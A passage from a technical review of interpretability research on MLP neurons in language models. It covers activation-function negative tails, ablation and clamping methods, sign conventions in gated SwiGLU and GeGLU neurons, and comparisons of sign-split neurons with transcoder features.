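These methods remove what varies between texts and keep what is constant. This matters for GELU's tail, which can act as a fixed offset or as a signal. Suppose an ungated GELU neuron has pre-activations of −0.5, −1 and −2 on three tokens, so its outputs are −0.154, −0.159 and −0.046. Clamping sets all three outputs to zero. Setting them to their average, −0.120, also removes the differences between tokens but keeps the offset, and the mean squared change is only about a sixth as large. If averaging avoided most of the damage that clamping causes, the model would have been relying on the offset, whereas if most of the damage remained, it would have been relying on the differences, as negative differentiation requires. Kong and colleagues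 don't report an experiment with averaging.

The measured effect of removing a component can depend heavily on the value that replaces it. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least harm to the model's predictions. No constant carries information about the input, so they attribute any extra harm from using zero to spoofing, in which the replacement value disrupts later computation. They tested GPT-2 small, a GELU model, on sentences where it has to name the person who receives something. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as zero, which on their account makes nearly nine tenths of the measured effect of zeroing an artefact. It did 33.0% as much harm as the component's mean output.

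They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a near-identical sentence with different names. This tends to be a small change because most of the sentence stays the same. Importance scores from zeroing had the lowest rank correlation with those from counterfactual ablation, at 0.590, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for the best constant.

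Those figures concern whole heads and blocks, and shouldn't be applied directly to single neurons. Zero is a less arbitrary value for an MLP neuron's activation. A neuron whose pre-activation is usually far below zero usually has an output close to zero, but an output of zero is unusual for a neuron whose pre-activation is usually around −1. Wasserstein neurons have irregular distributions by definition, so zero may suit some of them and not others.

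*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, compared several replacements for a neuron's activation, including its most common value, known as the peak. When half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B were ablated, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling activations from random or generated text reduced it to between 18% and 27%. Zero did well because most attention neurons have activations distributed symmetrically around it. The researchers deliberately left out MLP neurons, whose activation function favours positive values and whose peaks might differ most from zero.

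*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares setting units' activations to zero with setting them to their average over grammatical sentences. The study applied each method to the 1% of units most involved in particular grammatical constructions and measured the loss of accuracy. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or above, because average activations in those models were close to zero and the two methods did nearly the same thing. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations were often well away from zero. The choice of method therefore made the most difference in GPT-2, the GELU model most often used to study single neurons.

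*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units in image networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Image networks of that period mostly used ReLU, so their units probably output zero very often. The most neutral replacement value depends on the activation function and on where a unit's values normally lie.

A clamp also differs from all these methods because it leaves the neuron's positive values in place. In Li and Janson's terms it is a partial ablation, since the neuron's output still depends on the input. This makes a clamp a good way to test the effect of values on one side of zero, but it isn't covered by their guarantee that the best constant does the least harm.

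### Dropping most of the small outputs in LLaMA-2

A result from work on efficient computation seems at first to contradict Kong and colleagues. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, asked how many neurons a model can skip on each token without losing much performance. Like Luo and colleagues, they skipped every neuron whose contribution to the residual stream was shorter than a threshold. In LLaMA-2 7B, most contributions were short and a few were long. *ReLU² Wins* calls the short ones the tail of the distribution, which is unrelated to the negative tail of an activation function.

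At a threshold that skipped about 70% of neurons, the missing outputs added up to a vector about a fifth as long as the MLP's full output. Average performance on standard benchmarks fell by about 1%. The drop grew quickly after that, exceeding 5% when the model skipped 95% of neurons. LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters showed a similar relationship between the share of neurons skipped and the resulting error.

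LLaMA-2 uses SiLU gates, so many of the skipped neurons probably had negative gates. If 70% of outputs are dispensable, how can the negative gate values of 1% of neurons be essential? The two experiments choose what to remove in different ways. Here are four invented gated neurons whose write vectors have length 1, with a truncation threshold of 0.2:

| Gate value | Linear value | Activation | Truncation by size | Clamping this neuron |
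|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 6 | −1.67 | Keeps it | Removes it |
| −1.2 | −6 | 1.67 | Keeps it | Removes it |
| −4 | 0.5 | −0.04 | Removes it | Removes it |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.07 | Removes it | Keeps it |

For each token, Zhang and colleagues keep the neurons with the largest outputs, whatever the sign of the gate. A negative gate can still produce a large output if the linear value is large or the write vector is long. Kong and colleagues choose the neurons in advance and remove everything they output with a negative gate, however large. At 70% sparsity, Zhang and colleagues still keep 30% of the neurons on each token, which leaves ample room for the 1% that Kong and colleagues chose when the outputs of those neurons are large.

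So a model can do without most small outputs but still need a few particular neurons. The truncation result does rule out the stronger claim that the many small negative outputs are individually important throughout the network. Kong and colleagues' clamping results also suggest this: clamping 40% of Llama's low-WD neurons raised perplexity only as much as clamping 1% of its Wasserstein neurons.

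The two teams' evaluations also differed, as Zhang and colleagues used general benchmarks and did not test grammar. In Mistral, clamping Wasserstein neurons lowered the average of eight general benchmarks by about 1 point, while TSE accuracy fell by 30 points. If truncation damaged grammar in the same selective way, scores on general benchmarks might barely change. Running TSE on a truncated model would be an easy way to check this, and recording which Wasserstein neurons the threshold removes would test the explanation directly.

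### Independent evidence

Kong and colleagues presented their work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. No other group appears to have published a replication of the clamping experiment. A replication with more model families would be especially useful because the result in Qwen was weak.

The closest independent result comes from *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), which also disables about 1% of a model's neurons (5,228 of 458,752), chosen for their connection with grammatical categories. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the model's predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons was disabled in each layer. A small set of neurons can evidently have a large influence on grammar. But the study disabled the neurons completely, so its result could come entirely from positive activations. It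 also used grammatical category both to select neurons and to measure the effect, whereas a high WD has no built-in connection with grammar. And a change in part of speech isn't necessarily a mistake, since a noun or an adjective can often follow the same words.

### Dependence after training

If a replication and the better controls confirmed every result, clamping would show that these trained models depend on their neurons' negative pre-activations. It would not show that a model needs them to learn grammar, because a model trained without them might have learned the same thing in another way.

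*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* shows the difference between removing part of an activation function after training and training without it, in this case for positive values. Removing the strongly positive part of the gate's response from trained SwiGLU models increased the average loss per token by 0.40 in the model with 9 million parameters and by 0.96 in the one with 30 million, even though only a few percent of gate values lay in that region. Models trained from scratch with a gate that peaks at 0.88 and falls back towards zero for larger inputs ended up within about 0.1% of the SwiGLU models' loss, slightly better at the smaller size and slightly worse at the larger.

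The replacement gate, a multiple of tanh(*g*)/cosh(*g*), is an imperfect test because it also changes the negative side. Its dip below zero is as deep as its peak is high, so the models may have compensated for the missing positive values with stronger negative ones. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the results show that a trained model can depend heavily on part of an activation function that it could have learned to do without. Clamping gives a model no chance to adapt, unlike experiments that convert a trained model to ReLU and continue training it.

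## Signs in gated neurons

The linear value of a gated neuron can be positive or negative, so the neuron's activation can be −7 as easily as +7. A negative activation in Llama or Qwen may therefore come from the gate's negative tail or from a negative linear value combined with a positive gate.

### The four combinations

Researchers call a gate open when its value is positive and closed otherwise. The activations below follow from the formulas for SwiGLU and GeGLU.

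| Gate value | Linear value | SwiGLU activation | GeGLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7.05 | 7.82 |
| 2 | −4 | −7.05 | −7.82 |
| −2 | 4 | −0.95 | −0.18 |
| −2 | −4 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The activation has the same sign as the linear value when the gate is open. When the gate is closed, the signs are opposite because SiLU and GELU are negative for negative inputs.

An open gate with a negative linear value can produce a negative activation of any size. With a closed gate and a positive linear value, the activation can't go below −0.278 times the linear value in SwiGLU, or −0.170 times in GeGLU. To reach an activation of −1 this way, a SwiGLU neuron needs a linear value of at least 3.6 and a GeGLU neuron needs at least 5.9. If the gate is open with an input of 2, a linear value of about −0.57 is enough in SwiGLU, and about −0.51 in GeGLU.

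SwiGLU applies SiLU(*g*) = *g*σ(*g*) to the gate value *g*, so an open gate at *g* passes on σ(*g*)/σ(−*g*) = e^*g* times as much as a closed gate at −*g*. This factor is 2.7 at *g* = 1, 7.4 at 2 and 20 at 3. For GeGLU the factor is Φ(*g*)/Φ(−*g*), which is 5.3 at 1, 43 at 2 and about 740 at 3. Closed gates therefore matter much more in a SwiGLU model than in a GeGLU model with similar gate values.

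Large negative activations mostly come from open gates, but most negative activations may still come from closed ones. *Closed Gates Leak* found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed on a given token in the ten gated models it examined. If the linear value is negative half the time, whether the gate is open or closed, then the same share of negative activations comes from closed gates, and so from the tail.

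A ReGLU neuron has no negative tail because its gate uses ReLU, but it still subtracts its write vector whenever the gate is open and the linear value is negative. So strong negative firing in a gated model is no evidence that the model uses the negative region of its activation function. A researcher also has to check the sign of the gate value.

### The sign of an activation is a convention

Let *g* and *u* be the read vectors for the gate value and the linear value, and *w* the write vector. Reversing both *u* and *w* leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged:

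*f*(*g* · *x*) (−*u* · *x*) (−*w*) = *f*(*g* · *x*) (*u* · *x*) *w*

Flipping the signs of both a gated neuron's non-gate read vector and its output vector changes the sign of its activation but leaves its output the same. For example, an activation of +5 times the direction for "Italy" equals an activation of −5 times the opposite direction. The gate's read vector can't be flipped in this way because *f*(−*t*) isn't equal to −*f*(*t*). Neither can the read vector of an ungated GELU neuron, so a negative activation is meaningful in GPT-2, but the sign of an activation means little in Llama, which uses gated neurons.

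Real models contain neurons of both kinds. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that activates on "Italy" in an early layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with SwiGLU. Its gate vector points towards tokens such as "Italy" and "Rome", but its linear read vector and its write vector both point away from "Italy". Judging by these weights, the neuron strengthens "Italy" by firing negatively with its gate open.

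Training is equally likely to produce either version. The usual random starting weights are as likely to contain *u* and *w* as −*u* and −*w*, and gradient descent from the reversed start takes the same steps with the signs of *u* and *w* reversed. So, averaged over possible training runs, exactly half of the nonzero activations are negative if the architecture treats positive and negative linear values alike. The same argument applies to any group of neurons selected by their contributions, such as those that most raise the score of the correct next token, because reversing the signs leaves contributions unchanged.

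Because of the symmetry, close to half of the neurons behind a gated model's predictions should fire negatively. The same figure would be surprising in an ungated GELU model. The symmetry also affects searches for neurons that recur across training runs, like the one by Gurnee and colleagues. Two equivalent neurons in a gated model could have a correlation of −1, so a search for high positive correlations would miss about half of the matches.

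The reversal does not change the neuron's contribution, the sign of the gate value or the cosine between *u* and *w*, so these are the quantities to use when comparing gated neurons.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze studied 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They classified every neuron by the cosines between its three weight vectors, which are the gate vector, the linear read vector and the write vector. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The linear read vector and the write vector count as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5 and opposed if it is below −0.5. For the gate vector and the write vector, only the absolute value of the cosine matters, because its sign depends on the convention.

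| Class | Linear read vector and write vector | Gate vector and write vector | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Aligned | Related | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned | Not closely related | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposed | Related | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Not closely related | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Neither | Related | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Neither | Not closely related | 54.6% |

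The shares are calculated from their published counts for one version of the model and include the variants that they label atypical.

When its gate is open, an enrichment neuron adds more of the direction its linear value detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. Conditional enrichment and depletion neurons do the same, but their gates respond to a different direction. A proportional-change neuron writes along the direction its gate detects, and its linear value sets the amount and sign.

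Chance can't explain these alignments. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between two random vectors of that dimension has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is more than 30 standard deviations from zero.

The mix of classes changes similarly with depth in all 12 models, although the first layer varies a lot between models. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers. In the Llama model used as the main example, a quarter of all neurons belong to a class other than orthogonal output. This share rises to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The median cosine between the linear read vector and the write vector peaks in the early-middle layers and falls below zero towards the end, where depletion becomes more common.

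Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle neurons help with factual recall by adding related concepts to what the model already represents, such as "Dublin" when the residual stream contains "Ireland". This fits earlier work by other researchers, who had located such an enrichment stage in the early-middle layers. The late neurons might remove attributes that the model no longer needs for predicting the next token. Gerstner and Schütze did not test these ideas by disabling the neurons, and left that to later work.

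The boundaries between classes are somewhat arbitrary. One neuron in the case studies, which promotes "these" in contexts such as "these days", counts as conditional depletion because the cosine between its gate and write vectors is −0.4992. A cosine of −0.5001 would have put it outside the conditional class.

Two vectors with a low cosine can still respond to related things. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron can therefore use two quite different read vectors to check for the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. They argue that this makes detection more precise, because both values must be positive for the neuron to fire positively.

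The tail complicates that argument a little, because the neuron's activation is also positive when both values are negative. If both are 2, the activation is 3.52 in SwiGLU and 3.91 in GeGLU. If both are −2, it is 0.48 in SwiGLU and 0.09 in GeGLU. So the double check works well in GeGLU, while a SwiGLU neuron still responds weakly to the opposite of its concept.

### How a closed gate reverses a neuron

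Take a neuron whose write vector is α times its linear read vector, with the read vector scaled to length 1. If the stream contains an amount *a* of that direction, the linear value is *a* (leaving out normalisation), and the neuron adds α*f*(gate value)*a* in the same direction. The amount in the stream is therefore multiplied by

1 + α*f*(gate value)

A neuron is an enrichment neuron if α is positive and a depletion neuron if α is negative. The table shows the multiplier for α = 0.5 and α = −0.5.

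| Gate value | Enrichment, SwiGLU | Enrichment, GeGLU | Depletion, SwiGLU | Depletion, GeGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| −5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The enrichment neuron nearly doubles the direction when its gate is open and removes up to about a seventh of it when the gate is slightly closed. A depletion neuron does the reverse. Either neuron strengthens or weakens whatever amount of the direction is present, whether *a* is positive or negative.

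Most enrichment neurons have closed gates most of the time, so their weak effect is much more frequent than their strong one. Suppose the input to *f* is 2 when the gate is open and −1 when it is closed. The average of *f* is then negative if the gate is open on less than about 13% of tokens in SwiGLU, or about 7.5% in GeGLU. An enrichment neuron can therefore reduce its direction on average, even though its most visible effect is to increase it.

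*Closed Gates Leak* adds up this effect over whole layers. It classes a neuron as strengthening if its write vector has a positive dot product with its linear read vector, after adjusting for the normalisation weights, and as weakening otherwise. This division is broader than the classes above because it has no minimum cosine. Between 53% and 91% of neurons in the middle layers were strengthening. Together, the neurons in a gated MLP remove, on average, 15% to 46% of a direction that an earlier component has written into the stream.

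A simple calculation makes such figures plausible. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If half of the neurons each removed a tenth of their own direction, and the rest had no net effect, the average loss over all directions would be 7,168 × 0.1 / 4,096, or 17.5%. Small losses from individual neurons can therefore add up to a considerable loss across a layer, because the layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions.

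In seven of the ten models, the effects of open strengthening neurons and open weakening neurons roughly cancelled, so the closed gates accounted for the whole average reduction. The MLP's effect also varied widely across directions, and it amplified between a fifth and a third of them.

To test whether the tail causes the damping, beyond the correlation between gate states and damping, the study also removed the tail gradually while training Qwen2.5-0.5B further. The damping of the previous layer's contribution fell to about zero (−0.002), but stayed at 0.320 in a control model with the same extra training and an unchanged activation function. The damping therefore depended on the negative side of the gate.

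Most of the tail's combined effect looks like a general damping of whatever is in the stream. Patrawala and colleagues had proposed that each layer selectively rejects unsuitable features written by the one before. *Closed Gates Leak* tested this by comparing how much the next MLP damped a layer's contribution at the current token and the same layer's contribution at a different token. In every gated model, the MLP damped the unrelated contribution only slightly more. Individual neurons could still use the tail for something specific, but one can't assume a specific purpose each time a closed gate reverses a neuron.

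### The neuron for "again"

The best-documented candidate for a specific use is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a depletion neuron whose weights most clearly involve the token "again". *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for studying such neurons and uses this one as its example.

GLUScope records how the neurons of OLMo-7B behave on about 20 million tokens of the model's own training data. For every neuron, it counts how often each of the four sign combinations occurs and stores the 16 texts with the most extreme values in each. Neuroscope, the earlier website that inspired GLUScope, shows only a neuron's strongest activations overall. The GLUScope website shows a selection of neurons, and the data for all of them is in a published dataset.

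In the version of the neuron that GLUScope displays, the write vector points towards "again", and both read vectors point away from it.

| Gate | Linear value | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Positive | 15%, together with closed and positive | Promotes it | No clear pattern |
| Open | Negative | 67.7% | Suppresses it | Next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
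| Closed | Positive | 15%, together with open and positive | Suppresses it weakly | No clear pattern |
| Closed | Negative | 17.3% | Promotes it weakly | "Again" is correct or plausible, as after "once" |

When the gate is closed and the linear value is negative, both read vectors indicate that "again" is already a likely next token. The gate's tail gives a small negative number, and its product with the linear value is positive, so the neuron promotes "again" further. With ReLU in the gate, the neuron would do nothing in these contexts.

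The strongest activation of this kind was 1.58, while the neuron reached 3.48 when both values were positive. A list of the highest positive activations would therefore show the texts without a clear pattern and leave out those with one. SiLU never goes below −0.278, so an activation of 1.58 requires a linear value with a magnitude of at least 5.7, and the tail mattered here only because the linear value was that large.

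This neuron also illustrates the sign convention. In their earlier study, Gerstner and Schütze described it with its linear read vector and write vector reversed, and reported extremes of 5.12 and −3.48. GLUScope reports 3.48 and −5.12. The texts are the same in both papers, including one where "Meanwhile" follows the strongest activation, so the opposite signs don't mean that the neuron behaves differently.

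The evidence for the neuron's role is good but incomplete. The neuron is in the last layer, so no later layer can alter its output, and its effect on "again" is easier to infer from its weights than it would be for a neuron in the middle of the network. But Gerstner and Schütze didn't test how predictions change when the neuron or its tail is disabled. The pattern also comes from the strongest examples, and it may not hold for most of the 17.3% of tokens with this combination, where the activation is weaker.

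Negative firing does not always involve the tail. Another neuron from the earlier study promotes "when" by firing negatively. Its most negative activation, −6.14, came after "at" in a text that continued with "as soon as". The neuron's gate is open in such contexts, so it would work the same way with ReLU in the gate. The table gives the extremes for all six neurons in that study, in the original sign convention.

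| Class | Token promoted or suppressed | Highest activation | Lowest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | "review" | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| Conditional enrichment | "well" | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| Depletion | "again" | 5.12 | −3.48 |
| Conditional depletion | "these" | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| Proportional change | "when" | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| Orthogonal output | "there" | 14.41 | −2.31 |

In four of the six neurons, the largest activation of one sign is five or six times the size of the largest of the other. Gerstner and Schütze found that the stronger sign was often also easier to interpret. They chose these neurons because their write vectors strongly favour or disfavour a few tokens, and all six are in the last layers, so they aren't a fair sample of the model's neurons.

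A later paper, *Weakening neurons* (2026), by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, suggests that the "again" neuron may not be an isolated case. According to *Closed Gates Leak*, that paper found that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. When its gate is closed, a weakening neuron strengthens its direction, as the "again" neuron does after "once".

This finding may be compatible with a measurement in *Closed Gates Leak* that seems to conflict with it. There, closed weakening neurons contributed almost nothing to the damping of the previous layer's output (within 0.013 of zero, on a scale where 1 would remove it completely). That measurement is an average along one direction over many tokens, so a small group of neurons could have almost no influence on it and still matter a great deal for some predictions.

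### What the weights leave open

The weights of the "again" neuron predicted its signs poorly. In GLUScope's version, the cosine between its two read vectors is about 0.72. If the inputs were normally distributed around zero and varied equally in all directions, the gate and linear values would have the same sign on about 75% of tokens, and an open gate would coincide with a negative linear value on 12%. That combination actually occurred on 67.7% of tokens. Real inputs aren't centred on zero, and a constant part of the residual stream can push the gate value up and the linear value down on nearly every token.

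Such errors can lead to wrong labels. Gerstner and Schütze used the cosine between the read vectors to guess the activation's usual sign when deciding whether a gated neuron promotes or suppresses its tokens, a method they describe as not very trustworthy. The method labels the "again" neuron as predicting "again", but the activation counts show that the neuron suppresses "again" on more than two thirds of tokens.

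A neuron's weights also give only a hint of how often its gate is open. Using the GLUScope data, Gerstner and Schütze found that the cosine between a neuron's linear read vector and its write vector has a strong negative correlation with how often the gate is open. So neurons with the weights of enrichment neurons tend to have closed gates, while the gates of depletion neurons are open more often. The "again" neuron fits this pattern, with its gate open at least 67.7% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues had noticed something similar in ungated models, where neurons that fire very frequently nearly always write against what they read.

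In ungated GELU models, weights are a much better guide to a neuron's sign. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained such models with up to 405 million parameters. They compared the sign of the dot product between each neuron's read and write vectors with the sign of a second measure, which accounts for how the neuron responds to actual inputs. The signs matched for 96% to 99% of neurons in their two larger models.

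The reason for the difference lies in how each type of neuron responds to a small change in its input. For an ungated neuron, the response is the slope of GELU times the read vector. GELU's slope is negative below −0.752, but it was positive on average for nearly every neuron in these models. For a gated neuron, the response to a small change in *x* has two parts:

*f*(*g* · *x*) *u* + *f*′(*g* · *x*) (*u* · *x*) *g*

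The first part contains the value of the activation function, not its slope. This value is negative whenever the gate is closed, so the neuron then responds along −*u*. Oh and colleagues point out that the weights and the actual behaviour can then have opposite signs. They found an example in the first layers of OLMo-1B, where the MLP appears to amplify what it reads when judged by its weights, but not when measured on real inputs.

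This may also explain why older and newer models seem to do opposite things. In the largest models that Oh and colleagues trained, 83.2% of neurons wrote against what they read, compared with half before training. In gated models, the early-middle layers are full of neurons that write along what they read. But most gates are closed, so at any moment most of those neurons are reversed and write weakly against what they read. The MLPs of both designs can therefore reduce what they read.

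The late layers fit this explanation less well. There, ungated models have more amplifying neurons, while gated models have more depletion neurons, which tend to have open gates. The gated models would then be weakening directions in the layers where the ungated ones strengthen them. The comparison is rough because the ungated models are small and the studies define their neuron classes differently.

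Even if a researcher has the correct sign for a neuron's effect on its own direction, they can't infer its effect on the prediction from that sign. Oh and colleagues examined every neuron in their largest models and found that only about one in twelve directly and noticeably changed the next token's scores. Most of these were in the last quarter of the network. In seven out of ten, the neuron wrote against what it had detected and mainly affected neurons in later layers. To find out whether a small contribution from a closed gate changes anything for a neuron in the middle of a gated model, a researcher would need the neuron's weights, the signs of its gate and linear values on real text, and an intervention.

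## Testing interpretability methods that take the sign into account

Researchers usually label a neuron from the texts on which it is most active, which ignores its negative activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this method for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, a format that EleutherAI describes, and asked it for a short label. GPT-4 then predicted activations from the label alone, and they scored the label by how well these predictions matched the real activations.

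OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the labels and found a precision of 0.64 even for the best-scored neurons, so about a third of the activations these labels predicted didn't occur.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, built a graph for each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most, showing which tokens activate it and in what context. They warn that such texts can make a neuron look simpler than it is, but their own test also relied on them, using half to build the graph and the other half to check it. The test counted a neuron as firing only above half of its maximum activation, so it treated every negative activation as not firing.

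Ignoring a negative activation loses little in GPT-2, but it can lose much more in a gated model, where activations can be strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show a neuron from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B that they label "apology". The four activations they list for it run from −3.84 to −2.31, so a method that sorts texts from the highest activation down would put these texts at the very end. (Only one of the four contains an apology. The label seems to rest largely on the tokens listed as promoted, such as "sorry" and "apologies".)

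### Two features per neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations. The positive feature writes along the write vector, and the negative feature writes in the opposite direction. They argue that each feature also has a single effective read direction when the activation is strong.

To see why, write *G* = *g* · *x* for the gate value and *L* = *u* · *x* for the linear value. The activation is then *f*(*G*)*L*, and the formula from the previous section for its response to a small change in the input becomes

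*f*(*G*) *u* + *f*′(*G*) *L* *g*

When the gate is wide open, *f*(*G*) is close to *G* and the slope *f*′(*G*) is close to 1. Even at a gate value of 2, SiLU returns 1.76 and GELU returns 1.95, and both have a slope of about 1.09. The response is then roughly

*G* *u* + *L* *g*

If *L* is about equal to *G*, this is *G* times (*g* + *u*), so the neuron responds to the sum of its two read vectors. If *L* is about −*G*, it is *G* times (*u* − *g*). Moving the input along *g* − *u* then makes the activation more negative, so the negative feature responds to the difference *g* − *u*.

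An identity leads to the same result without derivatives:

*GL* = ¼[(*G* + *L*)² − (*G* − *L*)²]

*G* + *L* is the input's dot product with *g* + *u*, and *G* − *L* is its dot product with *g* − *u*. A strongly positive activation requires a large *G* + *L* and a small *G* − *L*, and a strongly negative activation requires the reverse.

The derivation assumes that the gate and linear values have similar magnitudes. With a gate value of 8 and a linear value of 2, the response is 8*u* + 2*g*, which leans towards *u*. If the read vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the response's cosine with *u* + *g* is still about 0.86. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average read direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. The gate was open in most of these strong activations, and positive and negative linear values were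 about equally common.

They also say the two effective directions, *g* + *u* and *g* − *u*, are nearly perpendicular because the read vectors *g* and *u* are. But the dot product of the effective directions is |*g*|² − |*u*|², so they are perpendicular when the read vectors have the same length, whatever the angle between *g* and *u*.

Splitting neurons this way removes the problem that the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention. Reversing both *u* and the write vector swaps the positive and negative features, so the pair stays the same.

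### Replacing an MLP with a few of its neurons

Researchers who consider neurons too polysemantic often use transcoders instead. A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP, trained to produce the same output from the same input. It typically has many more features than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active on any token. One transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 features per layer, of which around 47 are active at a time, while the MLP it replaces has 10,240 neurons. Each feature has a read direction (its encoder) and a write direction (its decoder), and its activation is never negative.

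For a fair comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the neurons with the largest activations on each token, regardless of sign, and set the rest to zero. They kept between 32 and 128 per layer. They then measured two kinds of error:

- Reconstruction error is the share of the variance in the MLP's output that the substitute fails to reproduce.
- Replacement error is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of a model that uses the substitutes.

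Without adjustment, the neurons did badly on both replacement error and reconstruction error. In Gemma 3 4B the reconstruction error was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower replacement error than the transcoders but still a higher reconstruction error. Extra terms, such as a linear path from the MLP's input, reduced the reconstruction error further without improving the predictions. So part of what transcoders reproduce seems to make little difference to what the model predicts.

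The comparison somewhat favours the neurons. Their linear maps were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better, while the transcoders were existing public releases. Giving the transcoders the same correction would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

### Sorting texts by feature

To test whether neurons are interpretable, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten texts that activate one feature and ten that activate another, then asked it which group a further text came from. The model would be right half the time by guessing, and should do much better if each feature has a recognisable theme. They ran 500 trials for each configuration.

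Sign-split neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the texts came from the top of each feature's range, but their scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder features' scores when the texts came from across the range. A neuron can therefore look monosemantic in a list of top examples but be polysemantic lower in its range.

Neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, fires on "red", but also on words to do with transparency, display and visibility. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active together with one for colours in general and one for similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". No single neuron isolates the meaning "red", but a transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained has a feature whose strongest examples contain only "red". Combining four neurons approximates that feature's write direction with a cosine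 similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone.

### Probing for concepts and for two-word phrases

Sparse probing tests whether a few neurons or features are enough to detect a concept. For each concept, the researcher selects the neurons or features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on them. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 tasks on topics including sentiment, code and language. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.

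With one neuron or feature per task, sign-split neurons outperformed transcoder features in all nine model-transcoder pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the average AUC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for transcoder features. The gap narrowed with more neurons or features per task, but the neurons stayed ahead.

The same method gave misleading evidence that neurons represent two-word phrases, in a test on 1,500 phrases such as "social security". The classifier had to distinguish texts containing the full phrase from texts containing only one of the two words. With eight neurons from a single early layer of Gemma 3 4B, it reached an average AUC of between 0.982 and 0.991. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best single neuron for each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most, that text contained the phrase in 0.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features.

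A neuron can therefore help detect a phrase without being specific to it. It may respond to a broader category, or to only one word in the phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that the high scores on the 113 other tasks could have the same weakness.

It's also unclear whether transcoders find phrase features that the model itself uses. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder passed the check on the top text for only 2.6% of phrases, while one trained with a different objective passed for 21.7%, although both had similar AUC. The training method evidently strongly affects whether phrase features appear.

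### Transcoder features that match neurons

Many transcoder features are close copies of sign-split neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a high cosine similarity with those of the same neuron. They use a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder, because the point that separates neuron features from other features varies slightly.

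| Model | Share of features, two thirds of the way through (cut-off 0.6) | Share of activations at that layer (cut-off 0.6) | Share of activations, average over the second half (cut-off 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

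Neuron features are usually a minority of a transcoder's features but fire far more often than the others. Their share of activations depends on the layer and the cut-off. Averaged over the second half of the model, they account for more than half of activations in seven of the 13 transcoders under the stricter cut-off. Their share is lower in the first half of most models.

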